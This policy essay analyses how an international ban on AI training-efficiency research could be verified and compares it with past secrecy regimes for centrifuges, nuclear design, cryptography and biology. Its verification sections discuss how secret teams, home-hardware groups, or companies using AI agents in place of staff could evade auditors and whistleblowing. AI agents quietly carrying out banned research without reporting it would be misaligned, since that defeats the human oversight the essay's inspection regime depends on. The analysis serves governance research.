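| Trust | States must trust officials to draw the line, and must be able to detect secret research | The public must trust auditors and the companies' logs; one country can start alone | Outsiders can check the research themselves, but each state must believe that the other will enforce the deal |

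If good methods come mostly from searches that use a lot of compute, a compute limit could achieve much of what a ban would, with less interference in science. But if a few people with a few chips can find much better methods, a compute limit would miss the discovery, and Plan A would spread it around the world. Only a ban would prohibit such small-scale research, which is also where a ban is hardest to enforce.

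Of the three options, publication would do the least to keep a fixed training cap effective, because everyone under the cap would get the best methods at once. But it would help people make better rules and notice when companies break them. Scher and colleagues also designed their agreement for states that don't trust each other, but they rely on inspectors to check compliance.

A limit on research compute could be combined with either a ban or full publication. A ban and full publication are harder to combine, because the MIRI draft would forbid people to publish some of the methods that Plan A would require them to publish. Larsen and Dean want the year gained by the 15 percent cap to go towards a more durable agreement, and they name both Plan A and the MIRI proposal as candidates.

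## Checking that banned research is not being done

Inspectors can check a compute cap by finding the chips and seeing what runs on them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort. A research ban is harder to check because inspectors have to find out what people are working on. Many useful experiments fit on a few computers, and some research needs no computer at all.

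Article IX of the MIRI draft gives each country duties at home and suggests methods that the United States and China could use to check everyone, including each other, for banned research. The agreement's Research Controls division would have to turn these suggestions into a working system.

### From the national agency to the whistleblower

Each country must have an agency, which would start by listing the researchers and organisations working close to restricted research, meaning work that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification. The agency would tell them what the ban covers and penalise those who break it. Researchers who had heard from the agency could ask about a doubtful project before starting it, and couldn't easily claim afterwards that they didn't know the rules.

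But the agency belongs to the government that other countries want to check. If that government is running a secret project, its own agency won't report it. This is the main reason the remaining steps matter.

US and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related fields. An interviewer could ask what someone is working on, with whom and on which machines, then check the answers against colleagues' answers and computer records. A dozen people questioned separately would struggle to keep a false story consistent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already interview operators when looking for undeclared nuclear material.

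The draft lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects researchers from bullying by foreign officials, but someone working on a secret state project is unlikely to admit it in front of their own government. The earlier text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would have an international agency conduct the interviews and doesn't mention oversight by the home state.

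Inspectors could also track where these people work. The programme that employed former Soviet weapons scientists is a precedent. Inspectors could learn very little from one job change, but if forty specialists in training methods left their jobs within a few months and none had a visible new employer, that would be worth investigating. The website version also proposed tracking researchers' "whereabouts", which the later paper dropped. Neither kind of tracking would reveal much about someone who keeps an ordinary job and does banned research in the evenings.

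Under the draft, the United States and China would provide resident auditors for organisations at high risk of breaking the ban, such as former AI research companies and projects that are difficult to distinguish from restricted research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, in which such auditors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system exists. AI agents could search the records for anything a human auditor should look at.

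The article responds to worries about trade secrets by arguing that the United States and China can already steal them from each other's companies. That may be true, but the argument is awkward for a research ban, because auditors who read everything would also learn any dangerous method they found. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are more cautious about what is ready now. They write that verification methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

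Research Controls would also receive each country's reports of accidental discoveries, helping inspectors see which fields keep producing restricted methods. A lack of reports from a field for years would be harder to interpret, since the draft doesn't promise to spare people who come forward from punishment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting by AI developers doesn't replace outside checks.

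Whistleblowers may be the best source on projects that a government is hiding. Article X of the draft protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith, along with relatives put at risk by the report. States may not retaliate, confidentiality agreements can't prevent reporting, and states must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues added these protections because the nuclear safeguards system encourages internal reporting but doesn't protect informants from retaliation by their government. States could also pay whistleblowers, though the drafters admit that this might look like paying people to defect.

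A credible tip can lead to a challenge inspection, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country can receive up to 20 of these a year. However, the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, though a veto would look suspicious.

### Inspecting the code of a training run

Inspectors have a more concrete way to find banned research in training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because they can check the developer's code against the whitelist before the run starts.

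An inspector could begin by comparing the run's code with the code from an earlier approved run. Much of it would probably be the same, so the inspector could concentrate on the changes and work out what each one calculates. Suppose the developer declares that the run uses AdamW, an approved optimizer. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (how the error changes as the parameter changes) and of the gradient's square, and uses them to decide how far to move the parameter. If the code also contains a step that reshapes whole matrices of updates, the optimizer isn't ordinary AdamW, even if the developer calls it that.

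The inspector must also check that the code being run is the approved code. The draft allows the technical body to request checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and to rerun declared work. An inspector could start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training with the approved code, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint closely enough.

The finished model provides another check. An unlisted method that doubled training efficiency would make the model look as if it had used twice the declared compute. By the formula in Ho and colleagues' 2025 benchmark study, this would raise its capability by

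0.168 × ln 2 ≈ 0.12 points

or about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Inspectors could easily mistake that for ordinary variation between models. A tenfold gain would add 0.39 points and be much harder to overlook. Test scores are therefore a useful backup for catching large gains, but inspectors would need to read the code to catch most small ones.

If inspectors find an unlisted method, it might come from a secret project or from an old paper that nobody thought to list. To learn who invented it and when, they would have to ask the developer for the method's history and check the answer against notes, earlier versions of the code and interviews.

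Code inspection can't find a method that nobody uses in a monitored run. It also works poorly for improvements in data. Inspectors can see the training text, but choosing better documents doesn't add unfamiliar code that they could notice.

### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because few people can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They give several head counts, each for a different group.

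The smallest group is the people critical to building frontier models, who probably number in the hundreds. The drafters call this a common belief and cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 people to spend the huge sums on computing power that such a model requires.

The drafters estimated the number of technical staff at leading companies by adding up the contributors named in six model announcements and papers: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They raised the total of 2,708 to about 5,000 to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that hadn't published enough detail, so nearly half of the estimate is not based on named contributors.

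They estimate that the top AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees. For hardware, they added up the workforces of ten chip and equipment companies and rounded the total from 896,000 to a million. Most of these people don't design AI chips, so the drafters suggest monitoring the companies instead of each employee. They also estimate that up to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million people had taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course.

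A rough calculation shows how the job changes with the size of the group. Suppose one official can prepare, conduct and write up 100 interviews a year, everyone is interviewed once a year, and 2 percent of innocent people give answers odd enough to start an investigation.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed | Innocent people investigated each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical to frontier development | 500 (for "hundreds") | 5 | 10 |
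| Technical staff at leading companies | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Attendees of top conferences | 70,000 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Employees of hardware companies | 1 million | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| People with basic AI skills | 10 million | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Two governments could manage the interviews in the first two rows without much trouble. Those in the third would require a large new agency, and those in the last are impractical. An agency could interview a random sample of the larger groups, but most people in them would then go years without speaking to an inspector.

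The smallest groups may be the wrong ones to watch. Luan was estimating who could lead a very expensive training project, but a ban on efficiency research also has to cover people who might find a better method with cheap experiments. A doctoral student could do that without having worked at a leading company. I would plan around the conference figure, although it still leaves out some capable people.

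### A company team and three people with ordinary computers

A hypothetical team of 30 works at a company that used to train frontier models and is now allowed only to run its existing ones. The team is secretly developing a better optimizer and does 300 test runs of 10^21 FLOP each, which is small enough to need no approval. Together, the runs would occupy 16 H100 chips for about a year and a half at 40 percent utilization. To finish sooner, the team needs a larger cluster, which the draft allows only in a monitored facility.

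This team would leave a lot of evidence. The cluster's records would show who started each job and how long it ran. Training moves much more data between chips than serving customers does, so network measurements could show that some of the chips were being used for training. An auditor could find successive versions of the code, charts comparing the new optimizer with the old one, and messages about the results. The 30 people on the team would also know about the research. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 79 percent.

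An auditor could still miss research that used very little compute. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. That would probably expose the 300 test runs, but in a large company, experiments as small as those behind AdamW would be far down the list. Auditors might also see the work and misjudge its purpose. A team could be trying to reduce the compute needed to run an existing model and find something that also reduces the compute needed for training.

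Three people testing a new approach to machine learning at home might have four good gaming graphics cards between them. If each card has a tenth of the performance of an H100, the four can do about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Even a single run lasting the whole year would reach only half of the draft's Monitored Threshold. That is still plenty of computation for research: in about three days, the cards could do as many operations as Barnett estimates the transformer paper's original experiments needed.

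The group has no employer, auditor or company records. Its electricity use is unremarkable and its training runs are legal, so even an inspector who found the computers would have to understand the code to know anything was wrong. If each person again has a 5 percent chance of reporting the project within a year, the chance of at least one report is 14 percent. The agency might notice if one of the three had worked on restricted research before, or if they tried to publish. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice most large efforts, but they recognise that a few researchers with common hardware would be harder to detect.

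Whether inspectors would see the discovery depends on how much compute it needs. A method whose benefits appear only in large runs, as much of the transformer's advantage did, is of limited use until the group gets access to a large cluster, where inspectors would read its code. If the method works well on four graphics cards, the group never has to face that inspection. The drafters worry about brain-inspired methods and other alternatives to today's neural networks for this reason, and Article IX is weakest against them.

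### When AI systems do the research

When the drafters made the head counts in 2025, they reasonably assumed that people would do the work. By July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed the letter calling for ways to pace automated AI research, and IFP claims that these companies are close to fully automating AI research.

Automating research undermines several of Article IX's methods. A company could assign a banned project to a thousand copies of a model and tell only two or three employees. Tracking employment would not reveal the project, inspectors would have few people to interview, and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. In the company case above, replacing 27 of the 30 staff with AI agents would cut the yearly chance of a report from 79 percent to 14 percent, unless the agents reported the project.

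Inspectors would therefore have to watch what finished models are used for. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model, and they aren't sure it is feasible. Chips do much the same kind of calculation when a model writes a better optimizer as when it answers a customer's tax question. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at the text going in and out of the model, which may contain private or military information. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how complete that monitoring is.

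Research done by AI systems can be easier to inspect than research done by people, who can develop ideas without writing them down. A company can log every instruction, program and result that passes through its models. Lifland and colleagues believe that auditors could learn to recognise AI research in a model's activity after some trial and error. They would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Dropping the exemptions under a research ban could stop AI systems from helping with useful safety work.

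Inspectors could also limit how companies use the models, so that they wouldn't have to judge every conversation. AI Frontiers suggests capping how long agents may work unsupervised, tracking how much compute a company spends on its own use of models, and requiring a human to start any training run. These rules would slow a large automated project inside a monitored company, but they wouldn't reach people running a public model on their own chips, where no outsider keeps a log. The three people in the second case could use many AI agents, and more as models became cheaper to run.

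### What would count as success

Whether all this is good enough depends on what the ban has to achieve. The most demanding standard is to catch every violation. If 20 small groups broke the ban and inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching them all would be only 12 percent, and 90 percent is far too optimistic for small projects.

The agreement doesn't need to meet this standard for most efficiency research, because a secret method is much less dangerous when its inventors can't get enough chips to use it. The agreement would need to come close for methods that let a small group build a dangerous system on unmonitored hardware, but no inspection system in the draft could guarantee that.

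Deterring most researchers is a more realistic goal. Scher and colleagues expect that most want to obey the law and keep a paying job, and suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication. Someone who broke the ban would give up the usual salary, colleagues and recognition, and would risk prison, so even a modest chance of detection might be enough to deter them. It would be less likely to deter scientists working for a government that wanted the results, since they wouldn't fear punishment at home. Deterring most researchers would also achieve less if the rest could use AI systems to do the missing work.

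A third standard is to slow progress enough for a falling cap to keep up. Inspectors can miss some violations and still meet it. If the cap fell from 10^24 to below 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could break it within a year without using a monitored facility. Unless regulators also tighten the limit on unmonitored chips, they can lower the cap only about fivefold. To make that last ten years, they need efficiency to improve by no more than

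5^(1/10) ≈ 1.17x a year

The table converts this into the share of today's research effort that could continue, under two assumptions about how the pace of progress depends on effort.

| Efficiency gain before the ban | Effort that could continue, if pace is proportional to effort | If pace follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 15% | 2.1% |
| 6x a year | 9% | 0.8% |
| 20x a year | 5% | 0.3% |

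Scher has guessed that criminalization would leave 1 to 10 percent of frontier research effort in place. With progress at 3x a year, the ban would work across that range if pace is proportional to effort, but only near the bottom of it under the square-root assumption. At 20x, the ban would fail under the square-root assumption even if 1 percent of the effort survived. The 20x row also overstates the ban's effect, because the ban wouldn't stop developers from copying and distilling existing models.

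Regulators also have to know how fast to lower the cap. Under Article XIII of the draft, the technical body can test models from declared training runs, which would reveal some of the progress the ban failed to stop. But the tests would miss methods used by hidden groups, so the cap would be too loose for the people most likely to break it. Regulators could allow for this by setting the cap lower from the start. If they assumed that hidden groups had methods three times as efficient as those inspectors could see, they would have to cut the cap to a third immediately, which would use up nearly seven of the ten years.

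## What earlier restrictions on research achieved

Scher and colleagues cite several past attempts by governments and scientists to restrict dangerous research as precedents for the MIRI draft. Most of these attempts delayed the spread of knowledge by a few months to fifteen years. Longer delays usually had a cause besides secrecy, such as a material that was very hard to make.

### Uranium enrichment

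The closest parallel to a ban on efficiency research is the attempt to keep better methods of enriching uranium secret. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making this material as the hardest step in building one. Enriching uranium means separating the rare isotope uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238.

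The physicist R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), compares the wartime enrichment works at Oak Ridge with what was possible by the 1960s. Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that fitted in a school cafeteria, ran on one diesel generator and made enough uranium for one bomb a year.

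A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. American physicists tried this during the war, but their machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project dropped the method in 1944. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck solved this problem while prisoners in the Soviet Union. They stood the rotor on a needle, let it balance itself as it spun instead of holding it rigidly, and drove it with electromagnetic fields. None of this needed special materials, and engineers had known most of the solutions since about 1900.

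In February 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need 4 megawatts of power. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needed hundreds or thousands of megawatts. The study, summarised in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), concluded that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. Going from 400 megawatts to 4, for example, is a hundredfold saving. Better algorithms save that much training compute in 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3x a year.

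#### The request of 1960

The US government had already tried once to stop centrifuges from spreading. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three from a West German firm, and the Allied occupation authorities refused at US urging. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes the episode using declassified documents. Brazil got the machines a few years later, after the occupation had ended.

By 1960 AEC officials thought about 20 countries could build a centrifuge plant. West Germany had the most advanced programme they knew of, and its scientists published their work. Zippe was working on an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. Classifying American research would have achieved little while German and Dutch scientists could publish theirs.

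US officials therefore visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 to discuss classifying new centrifuge work. The British had already classified theirs. The Germans and the Dutch were more willing to do the same than the State Department had expected, but West German law didn't let Bonn classify research that the British or Dutch left open, so the countries had to act together. German officials also worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, which their country had promised not to have. One American diplomat had warned that German companies might tell both governments "to go to hell".

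The Germans insisted on keeping the talks confidential, but someone leaked them to a trade newsletter. In October the story reached the front pages of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. That month West Germany publicly confirmed that it would classify the work, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. This unwritten understanding became known as the gentlemen's agreement.

Each government enforced the restrictions on centrifuge research through its own secrecy rules and export controls. A US Atomic Energy Commission guide listed what to keep secret, including the design of cascades (groups of connected centrifuges) and any new machine whose rotor wall moved at 400 metres per second or more. By the end of 1966, only about 500 to 600 Americans had held a security clearance for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

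The agreement covered only new developments, because nobody could withdraw what the Germans had already published. British experts pointed out that a country might be able to make bomb material using the open literature, though inefficiently. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, expected controls to hold only "for a while" but thought they were "worth trying". He also suggested selling American reactor fuel so cheaply that other countries wouldn't bother to develop their own.

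#### How centrifuges spread anyway

The secret lasted about 15 years. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole designs from the Dutch plant of URENCO, an enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up. As Burr notes, the designs alone weren't enough, and Khan's organisation also had to buy parts through secret networks. The technology then spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

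Other countries acquired centrifuges without stealing anything. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concludes that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or access to controlled materials. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp describes studying 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewing technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

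A test in the United States had already suggested that a small team could build centrifuges. Starting from the Soviet design that Zippe had brought with him, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people learned to make every part of a centrifuge and had a cascade running within 15 months.

Secrecy still caused some delay. In 1964 Union Carbide estimated that a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant, or five if it had some technical knowledge of American developments. A less industrial country would need about nine years, or seven with that knowledge. By these estimates, secrecy delayed a country building its own plant by two to three years. A delay of that length would be useful under a compute cap that holds for 4.2 years, but it is far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last.

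Many more countries could have built nuclear weapons than did. Kemp attributes this mainly to politics. Most governments valued their trade and security ties more than a bomb, and many came to see going without nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country. The secrecy agreement kept centrifuges from some countries for a while, but most governments' lack of interest in nuclear weapons mattered more in the long run. A ban on efficiency research would lack that advantage, because companies and governments very much want more capable AI.

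Inspectors couldn't make up for the lost secrecy either. In 1961 an Oak Ridge chemist, A. E. Cameron, judged that "the chances of locating a centrifuge plant are very poor" if its builders meant to hide it. Iran kept its centrifuge programme largely secret until 2002.

#### SILEX

SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a later enrichment method, is a more encouraging example. It uses a laser tuned to uranium-235 to change how molecules containing that isotope behave in a stream of gas, which makes them easier to separate. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing the process since 1992, with no connection to a weapons programme, when the US Department of Energy classified parts of it under the Atomic Energy Act (Federal Register, 2001).

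The owners of the enrichment technology didn't object to its classification. An official called the classification process "non-adversarial", according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). USEC, an American company, had bought the right to develop the technology in 1996. After classification, the owners could keep developing it and hope to sell enriched uranium one day, as long as they kept the details secret. Under the MIRI draft, the inventor of a prohibited training method would have no similar option.

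The government had classified private inventions before. In a correction, Secrecy News names a similar laser process and, according to a former official, some laser fusion technology from the early 1970s. It also describes a 1972 AEC notice telling anyone working on isotope separation to report a process once they had demonstrated it, so that the commission could advise them on classification. This is simpler than registering research plans because scientists don't have to predict what they will find, but the knowledge already exists by the time the government hears about it.

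Twenty-five years later, the engineering details still appear to be secret. CSIS's *SILEX* says physicists understand the basic principle well, but the company closely guards details such as laser wavelengths, pulse timing and the shape of the separator. An outsider can make some progress without them. Snyder's *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (2016), published in an open journal, presents a model of this kind of enrichment.

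It is hard to say how much of this was due to classification, because the process is difficult even for its owners. They demonstrated it at pilot scale only in 2025, 33 years after development began, and a rival might have needed just as long even if nothing had been classified. World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment technology moves to next level* quotes the chief executive of Silex saying that no other company has done this. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, is due to finish its safety evaluation of a commercial plant in January 2027. CSIS warns that laser enrichment plants would be small, use equipment common in other industries, and be harder to detect than centrifuge plants.

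### Nuclear weapon design

Under the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data on making atomic weapons are Restricted Data from the moment they exist, unless the government releases them. In theory, someone who sketched a bomb on a napkin could have to hand over the napkin, according to Secrecy News. The act backed the rule with fines and imprisonment. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for Article VIII, with their Research Controls division in the role of the officials who decide what stays secret.

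The rule didn't stop other countries for long. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. In 1964 the US weapons laboratory at Livermore began an experiment to see whether physicists could design a bomb without spies. It asked a few young scientists with no access to weapons secrets to try, and by 1967 they had a credible design based on public information.

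Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than knowledge of how they work, mainly because anyone with a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium to build it. A compute cap relies on chips in the same way. But while a better bomb design doesn't make enrichment much easier, a better training method directly reduces the number of chips a developer needs, much as the centrifuge made it easier to enrich uranium.

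#### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government used the act to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had taken everything from unclassified sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

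In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it took a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the magazine's article could help a medium-sized country move faster by showing it which "blind alleys" to avoid. As an example, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a basic step in the nuclear chain reaction, a mistake nobody noticed for about a year.

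Warren also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. This is weaker evidence that secrecy worked than it seems, because by his own account a country also needed the industry to build the bomb, which few had.

The injunction soon failed. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts how physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, describing the design. The government gave up the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, about eight months after the first court order.

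By going to court, the government had also publicly confirmed that Morland was roughly right. Prohibiting a particular training method under Research Controls would create the same problem. Scientists elsewhere would learn that the method worked well enough to be worth banning, which may be the most useful thing they could know about it.

#### Paying scientists to do something else

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), set up in 1994, paid these scientists to do civilian research. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for tracking where AI researchers work and for using money as well as penalties.

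The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the centre had made the world safer, but acknowledged that most of the scientists still worked at weapons institutes and might spend some of their time on weapons. US-funded projects employed about 6,500 senior weapons scientists in 2000. Estimates of the total number in the former Soviet states ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the projects reached between 9 and 22 percent of them.

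The money also went to people who had never been a risk. The US government's auditor, GAO, examined 97 projects in a separate programme run by the Department of Energy and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved didn't claim any weapons experience. Officials at ten institutes said the programme helped them recruit and keep younger staff, although it was meant to reduce the risk from existing weapons scientists.

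Cost would be less of a problem with AI. Paying all 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading companies $500,000 a year to work on something else would cost $2.5 billion, which is little compared with what those companies spend on chips. Unlike Soviet physicists in the 1990s, most of these people could also find other well-paid work. But paying them wouldn't reveal whether they continued the research in their spare time, and the agency could pay only people it already knew about.

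### Cryptography

Cryptography is the clearest case of a government trying to restrict research that needs almost no equipment. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can order inventors not to disclose, publish or even use inventions they have tried to patent. Scher and colleagues note that officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptographic inventions. US export rules also treated encryption as a weapon, so sending it abroad required a licence.

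The secrecy orders worked best when the people who received them did not contest them. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order covering a new encryption device. Davida and the university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months.

Agencies kept their own research secret for longer, but outsiders still made the same discoveries. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published essentially the same method, now called RSA, by 1978.

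By 1974, IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and agreed with the National Security Agency (NSA) to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it in 1990. Of these cases, this one is the closest to an AI company inventing a better training method and agreeing not to publish it. The secret lasted longer than RSA's partly because few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s, whereas far more people work on AI training now.

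#### Export controls and the Bernstein case

The export rules restricted products more than research. American companies often sold foreign customers versions with weak 40-bit keys, which hobbyists and students could break by the mid-1990s. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad despite the rules. The government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules were more lenient for paper than for software.

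Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, and that he would also have to register as an arms dealer. A district court ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court then decided to rehear the case, which set the panel's opinion aside.

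The court never finally decided that question, because the government changed the rules first. In 1996 the government had moved civilian encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export most strong encryption after a review. Exporters of publicly available source code had to do little more than notify the government. The courts contributed to these changes, as did the software industry, which was losing sales to foreign competitors and needed strong encryption for online shopping.

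The weapons rules delayed the use of better cryptographic methods in ordinary products but not their discovery, which makes them a mostly discouraging precedent for Article VIII. While the rules applied, Americans could still legally study, publish and use a great deal of strong cryptography at home, and the field grew rapidly. Scher and colleagues therefore overstate the rules' effect when they describe them as having prevented the private sector from developing and using cryptography more broadly until 1996.

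Export limits on encryption also did lasting damage. Web software continued to support the weak ciphers designed for export long after the law had changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick some websites and browsers into using them.

#### The findings of December 2026

Companies can also restrict research results without a government order. In "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (December 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

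The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. The secret will matter much less once most people have switched, and secrecy is easier to justify and maintain when people know roughly when it will end. A ban on efficiency research would have to last until scientists had solved alignment, and nobody knows when that will be.

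The announcement also shows that the secret may be hard to keep. Both companies found weaknesses on their own, so a third with a similar model might too, and it now knows there is something to look for. The Record reported in "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use. Cocks's method stayed secret for about four years when only people were looking for it, but with AI models looking too, the new findings could stay secret for much less time.

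### Biology

Biologists have sometimes stopped their own research. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. Scher and colleagues note that the rules still prohibited a few especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous microbes.

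The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. It could enforce them because it paid for much of the research, and a university that broke them could lose its grants. Compliance was voluntary for private companies. Colleagues noticed at least one violation. In 1977 a team working on the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the experiment by an approved method, but the violation still became public.

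The NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research within about three years, as experiments produced no sign of the feared accidents, and most of the work was exempt by the early 1980s. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will accept a pause when they share a concern and expect the pause to be short. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up a field for decades, since the participants wanted to do the research safely and weren't trying to prevent anyone from learning the results.

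#### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a virus to give it new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. A US advisory board recommended withholding key details but later reversed its position, and journals published both papers in 2012. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

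In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of risky proposals.

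The pause stopped particular experiments for three years. Officials knew where most of the work was because they were paying for it. The projects needed special laboratories, and few companies stood to make much money from the results. But the pause didn't apply to foreign governments or private funders, and it didn't restrict methods that scientists had already published.

Current US policy follows a May 2025 executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended that funding elsewhere until the government had written a new policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also called for a plan for research that the government doesn't fund, which the 2014 pause had left out. Most AI efficiency research also has no government funding, because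 private companies pay for it.

### How AI efficiency research compares

| Case | People involved | Rare equipment or material | Commercial value | Visibility of violations | How long the restriction held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 500 to 600 Americans with clearances by 1966 | Little, once manufacturing improved | High, for reactor fuel | Low | About 15 years, until Khan's theft |
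| SILEX | One main developer | Precisely tuned lasers and uranium gas | Potentially high | Low for a hidden plant | 25 years so far for engineering details |
| Hydrogen bomb design | Few outside government programmes | Bomb material and a large industry | None | High for weapons tests, low for design work | About eight months for the Progressive article |
| Cryptography | Few in the 1970s, many by the 1990s | None | Very high by the 1990s | High for publication, low for private work | About 4 years for RSA, 16 for differential cryptanalysis |
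| Recombinant DNA | About 140 at Asilomar, more in the field | Little | Low at first | Fairly high in funded laboratories | Rules relaxed from about 3 years |
| Gain-of-function | 21 projects in the US pause | High-security laboratories | Low | High for funded work | 3 years |
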